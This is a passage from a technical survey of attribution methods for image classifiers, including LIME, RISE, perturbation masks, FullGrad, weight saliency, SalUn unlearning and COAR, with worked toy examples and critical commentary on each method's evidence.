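On EfficientViT, HiLRP put its brightest pixel on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for competing methods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same paper reports that a fixed bright spot that ignores the image can do extremely well on this test when objects are large and centred. The check on the totals is probably more useful, because it can reveal a broken map that looks fine.

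### Classifiers with built-in attributions

One can design a network so that its score is already a sum over parts of the image, instead of explaining the network after training. BagNet does this in the simplest way, by computing class scores for each small patch separately and averaging them. B-cos networks compute a matrix that depends on the image and multiply the image by it, so each pixel's contribution is one term in that product. Their transformer version still starts with convolutional layers, which Jeanneret and colleagues see as a limitation because these layers mix neighbouring pixels.

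Jeanneret and colleagues' own design, the Hindered Transformer (HiT), removes connections from an ordinary vision transformer. The patches never exchange information with each other. Only the class token reads from them, and it skips the fully connected blocks, whose ReLU-like steps would mix the contributions together. The final class token is then a plain sum of the vectors $m_l(v)$ that each patch $v$ added in each layer $l$, and the linear classifier $W_c$ turns it into a sum of scores:

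$$S_c = \sum_v \sum_l W_c\, m_l(v)$$

The constants in the network, such as biases and the class token's starting value, don't belong to any patch, so HiT spreads them evenly across the patches. This doesn't affect which patches look most important.

These restrictions reduce accuracy, because the network can no longer use a snout to help identify the ear in the patch beside it. Jeanneret and colleagues consider the loss on their benchmarks reasonable for uses where people need to understand the decision. To recover some accuracy, they average neighbouring patches in 2-by-2 blocks as the network gets deeper. This makes the map less exact, because it gives each of the four patches a quarter of the block's credit even if one of them supplied all the evidence.

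An exact sum is easy to get. In any ReLU network without biases, the derivatives times the inputs add up exactly to the score, yet nobody considers such a network easy to understand. It matters more whether each term means what a user thinks it means. In HiT, each patch's attention weight still depends on the other patches, so the earlier example still applies. The map gives A the full score and B nothing. This accurately records what the network added up, but removing B would double the score.

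BagNet avoids this because it scores each patch independently, so dropping a patch's term from the sum changes the score by exactly the amount on the map. A deep network still computes each term, so the map can show that a patch containing an ear raised the score for "dog", but not whether the network responded to the ear's shape or the fur's texture.

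## Removing parts of the image

BagNet gives removal effects directly, but few other classifiers do. Anyone who can run a model can still estimate these effects by altering the image and comparing the scores. Many methods that do this need only the model's outputs, so they work even when its weights are secret.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, define what it means to run a classifier on part of an image. Let $x_S$ be the parts that stay. A removal rule extends the classifier $f$ to a function $F(x_S)$ that depends only on those parts and equals the ordinary score when nothing is missing. If $N$ is the set of all parts, the removal effect of a subset $A$ is

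$$\Delta_A = F(x) - F(x_{N \setminus A})$$

Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they fill the gaps, which output they measure, and how they combine the results for different subsets of parts into one explanation. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to copy the missing parts from a baseline image.

### Covering one place or many

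Zeiler and Fergus's method covers one block of the image at a time with a grey square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran this method with a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model.

To compare this with other methods, we can give the two-ear classifier a third pixel that it ignores. The score is still $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the image is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is black. Blackening any single pixel leaves the score at 1, so all three removal effects are 0 and the map does not distinguish the ears from the irrelevant pixel. Covering both ears with a larger square would lower the score to 0, but the square might also cover most of the dog's head.

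LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several regions at once. It divides the image into $M$ regions, often ones that follow the outlines of objects, and hides a random selection of them in each of many copies. It then fits a linear function to the scores:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_j \pi(z_j)\Big(f(z_j) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i^2$$

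$z_{ji}$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible in copy $j$ and 0 if not, and $f(z_j)$ is the score of that copy. The weight $\pi$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of region $i$. A typical run uses 1,000 copies. Kernel SHAP does the same kind of fit, but with weights that produce Shapley values.

If all eight masks of the three-pixel image are weighted equally and $\lambda = 0$, LIME gives the pixels 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But if $\pi$ gives weight only to the full image and the three copies with one pixel missing, all four scores are 1 and LIME gives 0, 0 and 0, as occlusion does. Whether LIME detects redundant evidence therefore depends on how much the copies may differ from the original. Sarpong and Commey include this choice among the assumptions they want papers to report.

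RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) skips the linear fit. It scores pixel $i$ by the average output over the random masks $m$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(m \odot x) \mid m_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[m_i]\, n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f(m^{(j)} \odot x)\; m^{(j)}_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels turn black. Masking each pixel independently could create tiny speckles that distort the model's prediction, and there would be far too many masks to sample. Petsiuk and colleagues instead fill a 7-by-7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training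 data may have contained few black sheep.

If each mask keeps each pixel of the three-pixel image with probability 1/2, the images that keep pixel 1 or pixel 2 always score 1. The images that keep pixel 3 score 1 unless the mask hides both ears, which happens a quarter of the time, so their average is 0.75. RISE does detect the redundant ears, but it gives 0.75 to a pixel that has no effect on the score, so its scores can only rank pixels. Subtracting the average score of the images that hide each pixel could turn them into something like removal effects, which are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

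The gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant pixels also shrinks as redundancy grows. If six pixels were each enough for "dog", the irrelevant pixel would score $1 - 1/64 = 0.984$ against 1 for the others. With 4,000 masks, random variation in how many of them show a given pixel shifts a score near 1 by about 0.016, which is as large as the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps for some images, which they attribute to the limited number of masks.

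### Searching for a mask

One can also search for the most informative mask instead of averaging over random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a small region whose removal destroys the score. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 at each position, and the objective is

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |\nabla m_i|^\beta + f\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \bar{x}\big)$$

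The first term penalises every pixel removed, the second penalises ragged edges, and the third is the score that remains. An optimiser adjusts the mask by following the gradient, so the method needs access to the model's gradients. It usually takes hundreds of steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

If we leave out the smoothness term and set $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, the best mask for the three-pixel image is (0, 0, 1), which removes both ears and keeps the irrelevant pixel. An optimiser that starts from the unmasked image may not find this mask, because the score is flat there and the only slope comes from the first term, which is smallest when the mask keeps every pixel. The search succeeds if it starts from a mask such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), where dimming either ear lowers the score. Saturation can therefore prevent the search from finding the best mask, even though the objective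 handles redundancy correctly.

Extremal perturbations, a 2019 method by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, fix the area $a$ of the visible region in advance and maximise the score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\,:\,\text{area}(m) = a}\; f\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \bar{x}\big)$$

This avoids balancing the score against the size of the mask, but each area needs its own search. It also has a different goal, which is to find pixels that are enough for the class. With an area of one pixel, keeping either ear works equally well, so the map will show one and omit the other. With an area of two, keeping one ear and the irrelevant pixel works as well as keeping both ears.

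| Method | Result for the three pixels | Typical cost for a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 441 runs (with a sliding square) |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1,000 runs |
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
| Smallest region to remove | Pixels 1 and 2 | Hundreds of forward and backward passes |
| Best single pixel to keep | Pixel 1 or pixel 2 | The same, for each area |

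### What to put in the gap

Black means "no evidence" in the toy example, but in a photograph a black square adds a new object with four sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier might label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a printed balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred area from its surroundings. A large object such as a mountain remains recognizable after blurring. Covert and colleagues don't count blurring as true removal, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

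Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the replacement pixels affect predictions. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel patches and blacked out increasing numbers of them. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model misclassified one picture of a flatworm whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient ones or a random selection.

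Across the whole set, predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important evidence cannot be the main reason for the change. Once a quarter of the image was black, the model's answers were largely unrelated to the picture. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a completely blurred photograph.

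This bias also affects the attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The patches agreed barely more than random selections would. Removing LIME's top-ranked patches also changed the model's predictions about as fast as removing random ones, and the same was true of masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method.

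Vision transformers also allow hidden patches to be dropped entirely, because they can process fewer patch vectors than usual. Jain and colleagues added position information to every patch, then discarded the vectors of the hidden patches before the first attention layer. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image removed, and its wrong answers tended to be related to the right one. Part of this is due to the network's design, since the same transformer also did much better than ResNet-50 when they blacked out patches instead, though dropping the patches worked better still.

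Dropping a patch from a transformer's input can affect the prediction differently from replacing the patch with a colour. In the earlier two-patch attention example, dropping patch B doubles the "dog" score, whereas a black patch B would still take some of the attention. Dropping works only on whole patches, and it does not suit methods that adjust a mask gradually, because a patch is either in or out. A steady prediction also does not prove that the measured removal effects are right. When patches were dropped, LIME's maps for ViT-S agreed perfectly across replacement colours, but only because dropping a patch involves no colour.

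### Natural-looking replacements

For convolutional networks, the main alternative to a plain or blurred patch is a realistic one. FIDO-CA, by Chang and colleagues (2018), hides part of the image and has a generative model, trained to produce realistic pictures, paint something plausible in the gap. In symbols,

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, \tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{x} \sim p_G(\,\cdot \mid x_S)$$

where $p_G$ is the generative model's distribution over ways to complete the image. The method then looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the score high while the model repaints the rest. Covert and colleagues favour the ideal version of this rule, which averages the score over every possible completion in proportion to its probability. They argue that no other rule is consistent with the axioms of probability.

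A good generative model may restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 1 if it detects an ear and 0 otherwise. If we hide the ear but leave the rest of the dog, the generative model might paint an ear back in nine times out of ten. The average effect of removing the ear is then only 0.1, although the classifier relies on nothing else. Covering the ear with a blank patch gives the correct effect of 1.

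Another classifier might ignore the sky but lower its "dog" score by 0.4 whenever the picture contains a black square. Blacking out a piece of sky would then give a removal effect of 0.4, while painting in more sky would give the correct value of 0. Neither replacement is right in both cases.

The dispute is partly about what the map is for. Covert and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, averaging over realistic completions measures how much information a feature provides. By that standard, 0.1 is reasonable for the ear because the rest of the dog already implies that it has one, but it would mislead someone checking whether the network uses the ear. Like conditional Shapley values, realistic replacements can also give credit to a watermark that the network ignores.

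Painting plain background over a suspected watermark in a corner is probably the best test, because it removes the mark without adding an odd-looking square. For the dog's ear, a blank patch at least guarantees that the ear is gone. Jain and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to trust a single colour on a convolutional network, and repeating the test with several colours takes little compute. A region's importance is more credible if it holds for all of them, though the tests could share the same error if every colour adds sharp edges.

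### Learning to rank pixels

All of these methods start again with every photograph. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, instead train a second network, the explainer, to produce the map in one pass. Their method, AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), trains it to put the pixels in an order that makes the classifier's probability fall quickly when they are deleted and rise quickly when they are added to a blank image. If $x^{-k}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels and $x^{+k}$ contains only those pixels, the loss to minimise is

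$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c(x^{-k}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c(x^{+k})$$

In the three-pixel example, with the score in place of the probability, deleting the ears first gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, and adding them first gives 1, 1 and 1. Starting with the irrelevant pixel gives 1, 1 and 0 for deletion and 0, 1 and 1 for addition. The loss is therefore lowest when both ears come first. As with RISE, the objective depends only on the order of the pixels, so the values on the map are not amounts of evidence.

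Sorting has no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged. AHA replaces it with a soft version. It computes $-(a_i - p_j)^2/\tau$ for every attribution $a_i$ and every target value $p_j$, where the targets are evenly spaced, one per rank. During training it adds random noise so that the explainer tries different orders. It then exponentiates these numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Each entry in the resulting table measures how strongly a region belongs to a rank. With two regions that score 0.9 and 0.6, targets of 1 and 0.5, $\tau = 0.1$ and no noise, the mask for the top region contains 82% of the first and 18% of the second. These proportions change smoothly with the scores, which gives the explainer a gradient to learn from.

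Schinagl and colleagues rank square regions of varying size and position during training to keep the explainer from exploiting odd single pixels. Training an explainer for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. The trained explainer produces a map in 0.016 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for TIS, which runs the transformer on many subsets of its patches. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 14,000 maps.

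The two methods' maps scored similarly on the measure that AHA optimises. AHA did slightly better on deletion (an average probability of 0.138 against 0.142, where lower is better) and worse on insertion (0.611 against 0.638, where higher is better). Three further gradient steps on each photograph improved AHA's results to 0.122 and 0.649, but raised the time to 0.55 seconds. The results still depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Without the extra steps, AHA's deletion result was 0.120 with black pixels and 0.162 with blurred ones.

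Another weakness of single-pass maps is that the explainer takes only the image and the class as input, so replacing the classifier would not change the map. In one experiment, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. An explainer trained on the original classifier first produced a map that highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. Up to five gradient steps using the new classifier moved the highlights towards the circle.

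## Which parameters a prediction is sensitive to

A class score depends on the network's parameters as well as on the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed that the score of a ReLU network splits exactly into a part for the pixels $x$ and a part for the biases $b$, the constants that units add to their weighted sums:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

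Each dot means multiplying every derivative by its own pixel or bias and adding up the products. For example, the network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ has one pixel and one bias. At $x = 1$, the derivative for the pixel is 2, so the pixel part is $2 \times 1 = 2$. The derivative for the bias is 1 and the bias is −1, so the bias part is −1. The two parts add up to the network's output, $2 - 1 = 1$.

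If we double every pixel and every bias but keep the weights fixed, every weighted sum and every ReLU output doubles, so the score doubles too. The same holds for any positive factor $k$, so $f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives the formula. Many networks also rescale each filter's output using averages stored during training. These averages act as extra biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

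As with the basic LRP rule, the two-ear classifier's whole score at (1, 1) goes to a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret count this as an advantage, because a saturated score gets a full explanation without a baseline. The explanation describes the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the ears contributed. The division among the biases also depends on how the network computes the score. In $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the credit goes to the 1 at the front. For non-negative pixels, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is the same function, but the credit goes to the constant inside the second ReLU. Only the total for all the biases is guaranteed to be the same in both versions.

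### Why a pixel map is one number short

Within any region of image space where no ReLU switches on or off, the score is a linear function, $w \cdot x + c$, with one slope per pixel and a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two properties of a pixel map. *Weak dependence* means that the map depends only on the region's slopes and constant, so every image in the region gets the same map. *Completeness* means that one can calculate the score from the map and the image, which is a looser requirement than the map adding up to the score. If there is a baseline, completeness means that one can calculate the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score from the image, the baseline and their maps. They prove that in general no pixel map has both properties.

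In the proof, the linear function for $D$ pixels has $D + 1$ numbers ($D$ slopes and an intercept), but the map has only $D$, so two different functions must share a map. Completeness would then give them the same score at every image in the region, which would make them the same function. The proof also requires the map to vary continuously with the weights, since otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. The result does not apply to networks without biases, or when the image and the baseline lie in the same region, because the slopes are enough in those cases.

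Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must break weak dependence. Take $f = x_1 + 3\min(1, x_2)$ with a black baseline. The slopes are 1 and 0 wherever $x_2$ is above 1, but the ranking from Integrated Gradients changes within that region. The second pixel ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5), where the shares are 1.5 and 3, and the first ranks higher at (4, 4), where they are 4 and 3. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example and call such reversals counter-intuitive. But the shares are right, because the second pixel supplied 3 in both cases. I think the theorem mainly proves that one map cannot show both sensitivities and shares, rather than exposing a defect in Integrated Gradients.

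The full set of pixel and bias terms has both properties, but it is too large to display as one heatmap, so Srinivas and Fleuret propose an approximation for convolutional networks called FullGrad. A filter adds its bias at every position, so its bias terms form a small map. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps and of the pixel terms, rescales them, stretches them to the size of the image and adds them up. The resulting heatmap no longer sums to the score. FullGrad did well when Srinivas and Fleuret deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs, but poorly on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the sign of the evidence matters. They advise choosing the processing to suit the evaluation measure the user cares about. A good result on that measure is then weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the user chose the processing to do well on it.

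### Finding the filters behind an error

Biases are a small minority of a network's parameters, and the split gives the weights no credit of their own. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, measured sensitivity to the weights, to find out which filters are responsible when a classifier gets an image wrong. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they compute the magnitude of the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error measure used in training, with respect to each parameter:

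$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The images have to come from outside the training set, because training pushes the derivatives of the loss on the training images towards zero. The loss is usually the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the softmax objection to gradient maps does not apply here.

The next step averages the scores within each filter. ResNet-50 has millions of weights, and a single weight is hard to interpret, but filters often detect something recognisable, such as an edge or a texture. Averaging rather than summing keeps large filters from ranking highly just because they contain more weights.

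The last step compares each filter with its own usual behaviour. If $\bar{s}_k$ is the average for filter $k$ on this image, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the held-out images, the final score is

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Without this step, filters in the early layers would dominate the list for most images, because nearly every image contains edges and these filters affect all the later layers. Suppose an early filter usually scores 10, give or take 2, and scores 11 on this image. A late filter usually scores 1, give or take 0.2, and scores 2. The early filter has the higher raw score, but its standardised score is 0.5, compared with 5 for the late filter.

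Misclassified images had higher standardised scores on average than correctly classified ones. Levin and colleagues see this as a sign that salient filters are the ones malfunctioning, but the loss would produce the same pattern even if they were not, because its derivatives shrink when the network assigns high probability to the right class and stay large when it assigns high probability to a wrong one.

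### Zeroing and tuning the salient filters

Levin and colleagues then tested whether the salient filters cause the errors. For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified, they zeroed the most salient filters and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random or least salient filters.

Zeroing the 100 most salient filters, about 0.4% of the total, lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters and no drop for the least salient. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because zeroing sensitive filters disturbs the output more than zeroing insensitive ones, and a strong disturbance tends to lower confidence in whatever class the network predicted. Zeroing the salient filters also lowered confidence on correctly classified images.

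The effect on the correct class is better evidence. The network's confidence in that class rose most when they zeroed about 20 salient filters, and the share of corrected errors peaked at 12% with about 30. Zeroing more than that destroyed abilities the network needed. Zeroing random filters corrected errors more slowly and never overtook zeroing salient ones in tests of up to 100 filters. But zeroing random filters, or even the least salient ones, also corrected some errors. A correction on a single image is therefore weak evidence that the filter caused the error, since some of these errors must be so marginal that almost any change can correct them.

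Zeroing is also an odd test for a derivative, which describes small changes. To first order, setting a weight $\theta_i$ to zero changes the loss by $-\theta_i\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \theta_i$, which depends on the weight's size and the derivative's sign. The saliency score includes neither. A filter can be highly salient because making its weights larger would reduce the loss, in which case zeroing it increases the loss.

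The second experiment matches what the score measures more closely. Levin and colleagues made a single training step on one misclassified image at a time, changing only some of the filters. They used the same step size for the most salient, least salient and random filters, because the most salient filters would otherwise have changed more due to their larger derivatives. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of the images as updating the whole network.

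A step on the most sensitive weights fixes the image used to find them, which is not very surprising, so they also looked at other images whose lists of filter scores, or saliency profiles, were most similar to the first image's. These neighbours came from ImageNet-v2, a separately collected set, and the network had misclassified all of them too. Tuning the salient filters on the first image corrected clearly more of its ten nearest neighbours than tuning random or least salient filters did, which suggests that the profiles identify a shared cause of error.

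The neighbours of a misclassified image do tend to share its mistake. Most involved the same two classes, such as beagles that the network took for basset hounds. In one group of beagles and basset hounds, the photographs either hid the legs or showed the dog from above, so the best clue to the breed was missing. When Levin and colleagues searched for neighbours by the activations of a late layer instead, they found photographs with a similar layout, most of which the network had classified correctly.

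Some neighbours had the opposite mistake, such as a basset hound classified as a beagle. This is probably because the profile uses magnitudes, and correcting either mistake changes many of the same weights but in opposite directions. A tuning step that helps correct one mistake would probably worsen the other.

Levin and colleagues also report that 89.0% of the nearest neighbours of correctly classified images were also correctly classified, compared with 10.8% for misclassified images. Standardisation may explain much of the 89.0%. When the network is confidently right, all the derivatives are close to zero, so the profile is close to $-\mu_k/\sigma_k$ for every filter, whatever the image shows.

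### From filters back to pixels

A list of filters means little to most people, so Levin and colleagues add a way to find the pixels that make those filters salient. They take the profile $\hat{s}$, multiply the entries of the ten most salient filters by 100, and call the result $s'$. Then they differentiate the distance between the two profiles with respect to the pixels:

$$M = \left|\nabla_x\, D\big(\hat{s}(x, y),\, s'\big)\right|$$

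$D$ is the cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction, regardless of their lengths. A pixel is bright on this map if changing it slightly would make the ten filters more or less dominant in the profile.

The main example is a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale". The map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not correct the label, which suggests that the network did not simply mistake the seal for a killer whale. Covering all of the brightest areas corrected the label, while covering areas that the map left dark made the error worse. Masking more of the highlighted areas reduced the saliency of the ten filters by up to 80%, which confirms that the map had highlighted the pixels that drive them.

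Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associates a sea creature next to a man-made structure with killer whales, because many ImageNet photographs of killer whales contain such structures. The effect is small, however, and a pasted patch also adds edges and may hide part of the scene.

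A larger experiment supports the method beyond this one photograph. It used a ResNet-50 trained on half of ImageNet's training images and examined the images it misclassified in the other half. In these images, masking the most salient pixels outside the box around the labelled object raised the probability of the correct class and lowered that of the wrong class, on average. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either probability.

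The method requires the correct label, because the loss depends on it. It can therefore help a developer investigate known errors, but it cannot warn a user that a new prediction is wrong. The scores are also local, so they can miss weights that matter when the output saturates, as in the two-ear classifier. Correcting one error can introduce others, as Levin and colleagues saw after their tuning steps. They present the tuning as a test of the scores rather than as a repair method.

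*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits image classifiers to reduce their reliance on spurious features. Part of its evidence is that the edited model's attribution maps look like those for the original, unaltered images, but this evidence can be no more reliable than the maps themselves.

### Weight saliency in unlearning

The most active use of weight saliency in image models is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training images without retraining the network from scratch. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the derivative of the loss on the images to be forgotten, $\ell_f$, and select the weights where its magnitude reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

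$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\partial \ell_f / \partial \theta_i| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is usually the median, which selects half of the weights. Training then updates only the selected weights, using random wrong labels for the unwanted images and correct labels for the rest.

In one test, Fan and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and compared it with a network retrained without them. They averaged the gap between the two networks over four percentages: accuracy on the forgotten images, on the remaining ones and on test images, and the result of an attack meant to identify which images were in the training set. The average gap was 7.15 points for random labelling without the mask and 1.15 with it. The whole procedure took under 3 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining.

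Nearly all of that improvement was in the gap on the guessing attack, which fell from 24.48 points to 1.51. The gap in accuracy on the forgotten images hardly changed. The mask also helped some unlearning methods much more than others. For gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted images, the average gap only fell from 4.12 to 4.06.

Comparing a mask with no mask doesn't show whether it matters which weights are chosen, or only that half of them stay fixed. Fan and colleagues tried a random mask for image generators, and the example pictures came out noisier or worse. *WSS-CL* (2025) keeps the idea for image classifiers but replaces the yes-or-no mask with graded weights. Fan and colleagues had also tried a softer variant, which did less well than the yes-or-no mask.

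In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for classifiers. They made a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class at a time, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, and kept everything else the same. In all three cases the network stopped predicting the class altogether. To check whether the class had also gone from the network's internal activations, they averaged the late-layer activations for five images of the class, then tested whether other images of it were closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes.

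| Network | Images of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

The choice of weights did not affect how much of the class remained. This measure was uninformative on CIFAR-100, because even the retrained network was at most a few points better than an untrained one, but the three versions were again equivalent on a second measure.

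The masks were barely specific to the class, either. Habbati and colleagues measured overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves of a network overlap by 0.33. SalUn's masks for two different classes overlapped by 0.397, and a mask for one class overlapped by 0.395 with a mask computed from all the images to be kept. SalUn doesn't standardise derivatives as Levin and colleagues do, so weights with large derivatives for every class can fill much of the mask. Standardising might make the masks more specific. However, Habbati and colleagues briefly tried a related idea, subtracting the average derivative for the kept images, and it did not help much for the one class they tested.

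These results undermine the idea that the mask maps where the network stores a class, at least for this one small convolutional network. They do not overturn Fan and colleagues' figures, which concern forgetting scattered images and mostly measure the network's outputs.

Habbati and colleagues first explained the equivalence of the three versions by where the derivatives are concentrated. On CIFAR-10, the last part of the network accounts for about 92% of the derivatives' total squared size, so all three versions mostly change the same layers. The researchers then froze the final block and the classification layer and updated only the earlier layers. The network still almost completely stopped predicting the class, so this effect did not require updating the weights with the largest derivatives.

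## Predicting the effect of removing parameters

A derivative describes a slight change to a weight, but someone who wants to edit or debug a network may need to know what happens when whole filters stop working. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat this as a prediction problem. Take all the components of a network, such as its filters, and let $m_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. A component attribution for one image is a list of scores $w_i$ and a constant $b$ that predict the network's output $f$ after any ablation:

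$$f(m_1, \dots, m_N) \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

To check the scores, one can ablate a new set of components, run the image again and compare the output with the prediction.

### Earlier measures and two redundant filters

Several older measures also score each component. Leave-one-out ablates one component at a time and records how far the output falls. Gradient times parameter approximates that fall from a single backward pass, by multiplying each weight by the output's derivative with respect to it and summing the products within the component.

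*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, a neuron's share of the score under Integrated Gradients. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) points out that conductance is a path method applied to the neurons themselves. Leino and colleagues (2018) also adapted Integrated Gradients to define internal influence, which treats one layer's output as the input to the layers after it.

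*Neuron Shapley* (2020), by Ghorbani and Zou, treats a network's neurons as the players in a Shapley calculation and samples sets of neurons adaptively to find the neurons with large scores. They used it to look for neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons that make a network vulnerable to attack.

These measures can differ. Suppose two filters both detect a dog's ear, and the output is 0 if both are ablated and 1 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each filter a score of 0. Linear regression over all four cases gives each a coefficient of 0.5, with an intercept of 0.25. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each.

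| Filters intact | Output | Leave-one-out prediction | Regression prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The regression's predictions are all off by 0.25, because no sum of two fixed scores fits this function. But the regression does predict that removing both filters is much worse than removing one, while leave-one-out predicts that removing both is harmless.

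### COAR

Shah and colleagues' method, COAR (component attribution via regression), runs the same kind of regression on real networks. For each image, it does the following:

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the correct-class margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
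3. Repeat this many times with different sets.
4. Fit $b$ and the $w_i$ to the recorded margins by least squares.

The margin is positive exactly when the network's prediction is correct. It is a difference between two class scores, so the softmax objection to gradient maps does not apply, but like the parameter saliency of Levin and colleagues, it requires the correct label.

| Network | Components | Ablated each time | Runs per image |
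|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

This takes a lot of computation compared with RISE, which needs at most 8,000 runs for a heatmap. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still works with a half to a fifth as many runs, though it is slightly less accurate.

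The scores depend on the fraction of filters ablated each time. In the two-filter example, losing the first filter matters only when the second is gone too. If each filter has a 5% chance of being ablated, the regression gives each one a score of 0.05 instead of 0.5. As the fraction shrinks, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. COAR therefore assigns low scores to two filters that can fully replace each other, at least with the settings in the table. Larger fractions would help, but they can damage the network. Ablating 15% of the filters caused a large drop in accuracy for the ResNets, though not for the vision transformer.

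### How good the predictions are

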